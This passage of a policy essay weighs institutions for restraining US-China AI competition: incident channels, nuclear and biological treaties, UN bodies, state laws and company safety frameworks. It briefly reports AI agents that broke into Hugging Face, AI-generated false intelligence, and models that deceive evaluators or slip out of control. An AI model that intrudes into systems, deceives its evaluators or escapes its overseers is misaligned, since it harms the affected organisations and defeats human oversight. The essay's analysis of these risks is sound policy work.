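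The two navies signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972, which required captains to keep their distance and not to aim their guns at each other's ships in mock attacks. Both measures dealt with the kind of accident that nearly happened aboard B-59, and neither limited the number of weapons on either side. There is already a reason to adopt similar measures for AI. War on the Rocks reports that false intelligence produced by AI almost brought Washington and Beijing to war in 2026, during the American campaign against Iran.

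China's record with such arrangements is less encouraging. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend a standing dialogue that draws on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers discuss dangerous encounters at sea. They argue that such talks can last if the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides benefit. But China cancelled the maritime meetings in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until April 2024. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Beijing has tended to show displeasure by cutting contact at the times when an accident would be most dangerous.

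Even a working channel can do harm if a government is slow to use it. In the earlier example of American agents breaking into a Chinese laboratory, Beijing at first thought sabotage twice as likely as an accident. Suppose Washington would report 80% of real accidents before Beijing discovered them, and would also falsely report 10% of its sabotage as accidental. A prompt report lowers Beijing's estimate of the probability of sabotage from 67% to 20%. If no report comes, the estimate rises to 90%, whereas without a channel it would have stayed at 67%.

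How quickly Washington could report an incident depends on how quickly companies inform it. In July, OpenAI identified its own models as the intruders five days after Hugging Face published its account of the intrusion. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need to require major AI companies to report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other. California already gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York will allow 72 hours from January 2027. These laws help, but the reports go to state agencies, and 15 days is a long time to leave a foreign government unsure whether it is under attack.

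The two sides must also decide what belongs on the channel. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects them to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* proposes a narrow, voluntary channel in routine use, with clearly hostile acts by states handled elsewhere. That is sensible for clear cases, but in the most dangerous incidents the two governments would have to talk before anyone knew whether a state was responsible.

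Bharath Reddy of the Takshashila Institution, an Indian research centre, considers incident management the most feasible kind of cooperation because it doesn't require the United States and China to agree about superintelligence. He ranks it ahead of common testing standards in The Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable AI systems*. Unofficial talks have done some of the preparatory work for both. At a meeting in Dubai in November 2025, American and Chinese experts worked through scenarios and came to better understand the terms each side uses for loss of control, according to CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025).

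Confidence-building measures could support a pause as well as prevent accidents, but they would have to provide much stronger evidence of a rival's intentions when the risk of catastrophe is lower. In a Stag Hunt with the usual values and a 20% risk of catastrophe, a state that is 30% confident that its rival will pause has to become 40% confident before pausing is worthwhile. Good conduct in talks would raise its confidence enough if that conduct were 1.6 times as likely from a rival that meant to pause as from one that meant to build. At a 10% risk, the state has to become 90% confident, and the same conduct would have to be 21 times as likely from a rival that meant to pause.

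Regular meetings, prompt reports of accidents and shared test results might meet the lower standard. They probably couldn't meet the higher one, since a government planning to cheat could also attend the meetings and report its accidents. Talks also don't change the payoffs. If Trump thinks the danger is a hoax, more confidence in Beijing's restraint would only make him surer of winning.

### What nuclear and biological treaties offer as models

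The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is the best large-scale example of states accepting restraint under inspection. Nearly every state belongs to it, and all but five members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that the members who made this promise are not diverting nuclear material. The agency counts 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb and aims to detect the loss of that much separated plutonium within about a month. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, but nine have it today.

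The treaty's success is little evidence that the strongest powers can restrain one another. The five recognised nuclear states, including the United States, Russia and China, kept their weapons and promised only to negotiate in good faith about disarmament. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. An AI agency on this model could help the United States and China prevent other countries from building superintelligence, but it would not stop either of them from building it. Both might well want such an agency, as the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Mearsheimer would expect this from an institution that great powers design.

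The IAEA also failed to uncover the extent of Iraq's secret weapons programme until after the Gulf War of 1991, even though Iraq was a member in good standing and ran the programme near sites that inspectors visited. The agency's members took until 1997 to agree on the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access to look for hidden work, and states may still choose whether to accept it. An AI agency would have to fix such a gap in less than six years.

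Punishment has been just as uneven. The agency can report a violation to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the treaty, tested a bomb in 2006 and has kept its arsenal despite heavy sanctions. Iran suspended cooperation with the inspectors in July 2025, after Israel and the United States had bombed its nuclear sites. States could resist a register of data centres in the same ways.

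Arms control between the superpowers passed some of the tests that the Non-Proliferation Treaty fails. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed up to 18 inspections a year on each side. The two countries also exchanged thousands of notifications about the movement and status of their weapons. But the inspectors had an easier job than they would with AI, because a few dozen hidden warheads, unlike a hidden superintelligence project, would not have given either side a decisive advantage.

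Even so, the treaty didn't survive the collapse of relations. The pandemic stopped inspections in 2020, Russia suspended its participation in 2023 over the war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Washington now wants any replacement to include China (Ozimek, 2026, *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*). The Chinese view in Global Times is that three-way negotiations are neither fair nor realistic while China's arsenal is so much smaller. In AI, by contrast, the leader, the United States, refuses a limit. An equal ceiling on AI would suit China better than one on nuclear weapons, because China could catch up while the United States waited.

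Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin agreed in Shenzhen to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Xinhua's full text of the *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) contains no weapons limits and no reference to AI.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no system for checking compliance, and the Soviet Union secretly violated it for years. The Soviet Union had sponsored the treaty with the United States and Britain. Soon after signing it in 1972, the Soviet government founded Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories that came to employ tens of thousands of people to develop and produce biological weapons. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a violation but couldn't prove it, and the treaty's only remedy was a complaint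 to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Firm evidence came in 1989, when a Biopreparat director, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

By then the treaty had been in force for over 14 years. In the repeated game with payoffs of 5, 3 and 1 and two-month rounds, punishment that comes this late deters only a state with a discount factor above 0.99. Yet the United States did not resume its own programme when it became suspicious. President Nixon had ended it in 1969, before the treaty existed, partly because his advisers saw little military use for germ weapons in a country that had nuclear ones. The United States was therefore playing something close to Harmony, and it gave up nothing by joining the treaty.

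Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. Inspections might have corrected that belief, although it is far from clear that Soviet leaders would have stopped. An unverified pause on AI could fail the same way, with one side secretly building and telling its scientists that the other side was too. Unlike with biological weapons, however, few American officials regard superintelligence as militarily useless.

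All these treaties are slow to change. By contrast, the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement to protect the ozone layer, allows a two-thirds vote of its members to tighten limits on chemicals it already covers, and the new limits bind every member without further ratification. A treaty that lowered its ceiling on computing power as algorithms improved would need a similar procedure. With only two rivals as members, however, each could veto any change, so the original text would probably have to include the lower limits.

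### What the United Nations can offer

The General Assembly set up two bodies on AI in August 2025. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts who report each year on AI's risks and benefits, and the other is a Global Dialogue, where governments and other interested groups discuss how to govern it. Nearly every country belongs to the United Nations, but the two bodies deal only with non-military AI and cannot inspect laboratories or penalise states. In February 2026 the United States voted against the appointment of the panel's members. Reddy recounts in The Indian Express that Trump, in his speech to the General Assembly in September, rejected the international cooperation that Altman and Amodei had called for.

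A panel that only writes reports could still matter. In Papenhausen's example, a government that raises its estimate of the risk from 5% to 10% moves from a Prisoner's Dilemma to a Stag Hunt, so a trusted scientific estimate could do more for restraint than a weak treaty. It could also weaken restraint if the experts judged the danger to be small. But the government that most needs persuading currently opposes the panel.

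Britain hopes to get around this obstacle. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use its G20 presidency to agree on an AI safety pact at a summit in Manchester in November 2027, according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which summarises reporting by Politico. One person involved describes the approach as close to a coalition of the willing. Such a group could develop testing standards and inspection methods for others to adopt later, but it couldn't restrain the race without the consent of the two states running it.

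### Why rules that bind companies don't bind states

Domestic laws are backed by courts, investigators and fines, which most international institutions lack. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and protects employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and an Illinois law will add annual independent audits from 2028. But the fines are small. New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million, less than 0.2% of any covered developer's annual revenue.

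These laws would not work as arms control even with bigger fines. American states cannot regulate the federal government, and Congress could override their AI laws. The European Union's AI Act is broader, but it doesn't apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A government could therefore free a company's most advanced project from most of the rules by taking it over and moving it to a defence laboratory.

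China's laws have a similar gap. The analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that the binding duties fall on companies that offer generative AI to the public. Regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms behind these services. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 lists models that deceive their evaluators or improve themselves among the dangers, but it is only guidance. By Zhao's account, the binding rules on public services would not cover a laboratory that worked only for the state.

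A foreign rival also can't enforce these laws. Beijing can't sue in a California court if Washington lets a company ignore its own safety framework, and an American employee who took evidence of a violation to the Chinese embassy might go to prison. Because the laws don't make American restraint depend on Chinese restraint, they give China no reason to hold back.

Domestic rules can still help a rival judge what a country is doing. Foreign readers can see published frameworks and audit reports, and repealing a law takes time and usually involves a public argument. If Congress had to repeal a statute before American companies could resume building, China would get some warning that a pause was about to end, whereas a secret presidential order would give it none.

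Company safety frameworks are weaker than laws because companies can rewrite them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to stop training more capable models whenever it could not guarantee adequate safety measures in advance, explaining that unilateral commitments made less sense while competitors raced ahead. Both companies behaved like players in a Stag Hunt, willing to hold back only if the others did. Governments can require all the companies in their own country to hold back, but the White House has so far declined to do so.

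### Reform that needs no agreement

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan doubt that AI will change the world as fast as its capabilities improve. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they accept that AI is transformative and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. But they expect the pace of human and organisational change to determine its effects. They call for institutional reform and consider societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

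If they are right, the revision test would be easier to pass, because governments would have years to see what a new capability does before it altered the balance of power. Resilience also needs no treaty, so each government can begin without waiting for the other. Like the rideout strategy, it reduces what a country loses if its rival cheats. The same reforms would provide much of what the incident channel lacks, including mandatory reporting and officials who understand the technology.

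Their argument is weaker for military uses that need little social change. Hospitals and tax offices may take a decade to reorganise around AI, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face needed only six days and did not depend on anyone's cooperation. Resilience would have to improve quickly where AI can do damage without first being useful to anyone, such as in computer networks and power grids. Resilience also does little to address loss of control, because a country that can withstand a rival's cyberattack may still be helpless against a system that its rival can no longer stop.

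The table applies the five tests to each institution in its own field, so the entries for the nuclear and biological treaties concern weapons, not AI.

| Institution | Membership | Communication | Checking | Cost of cheating | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-China statement on nuclear use, 2024 | Both leading AI states, but not Russia | None | None | Reputation only | No procedure |
| US-China AI dialogue and incident channel | Both leading AI states | Promised, with no starting date | None | None | Easy, since there are few rules |
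| Shenzhen understanding on military AI | Both leading AI states | None | None | Reputation only | No published text to revise |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Nearly all states, over American objections | Scheduled meetings | None | None | Annual reports, but no binding rules |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty and IAEA | Most states, but five may keep their weapons | Regular reports | Strong at declared sites, weaker elsewhere | Sanctions, if no permanent member objects | Slow |
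| New START, until February 2026 | United States and Russia, but not China | Frequent notifications | Strong until 2020 | The other side could leave | Slow, with one extension allowed |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Most states | Consultations | None | Low, since a permanent member can veto action | Slow |
| State laws and the EU AI Act | Companies, not governments | Incident reports within hours or days | Some, with audits in Illinois from 2028 | Fines | Slow |
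| Company safety frameworks | Companies that choose to have one | Published reports | Mostly by the company itself | Reputation, and fines where a law applies | Fast, including to weaken them |
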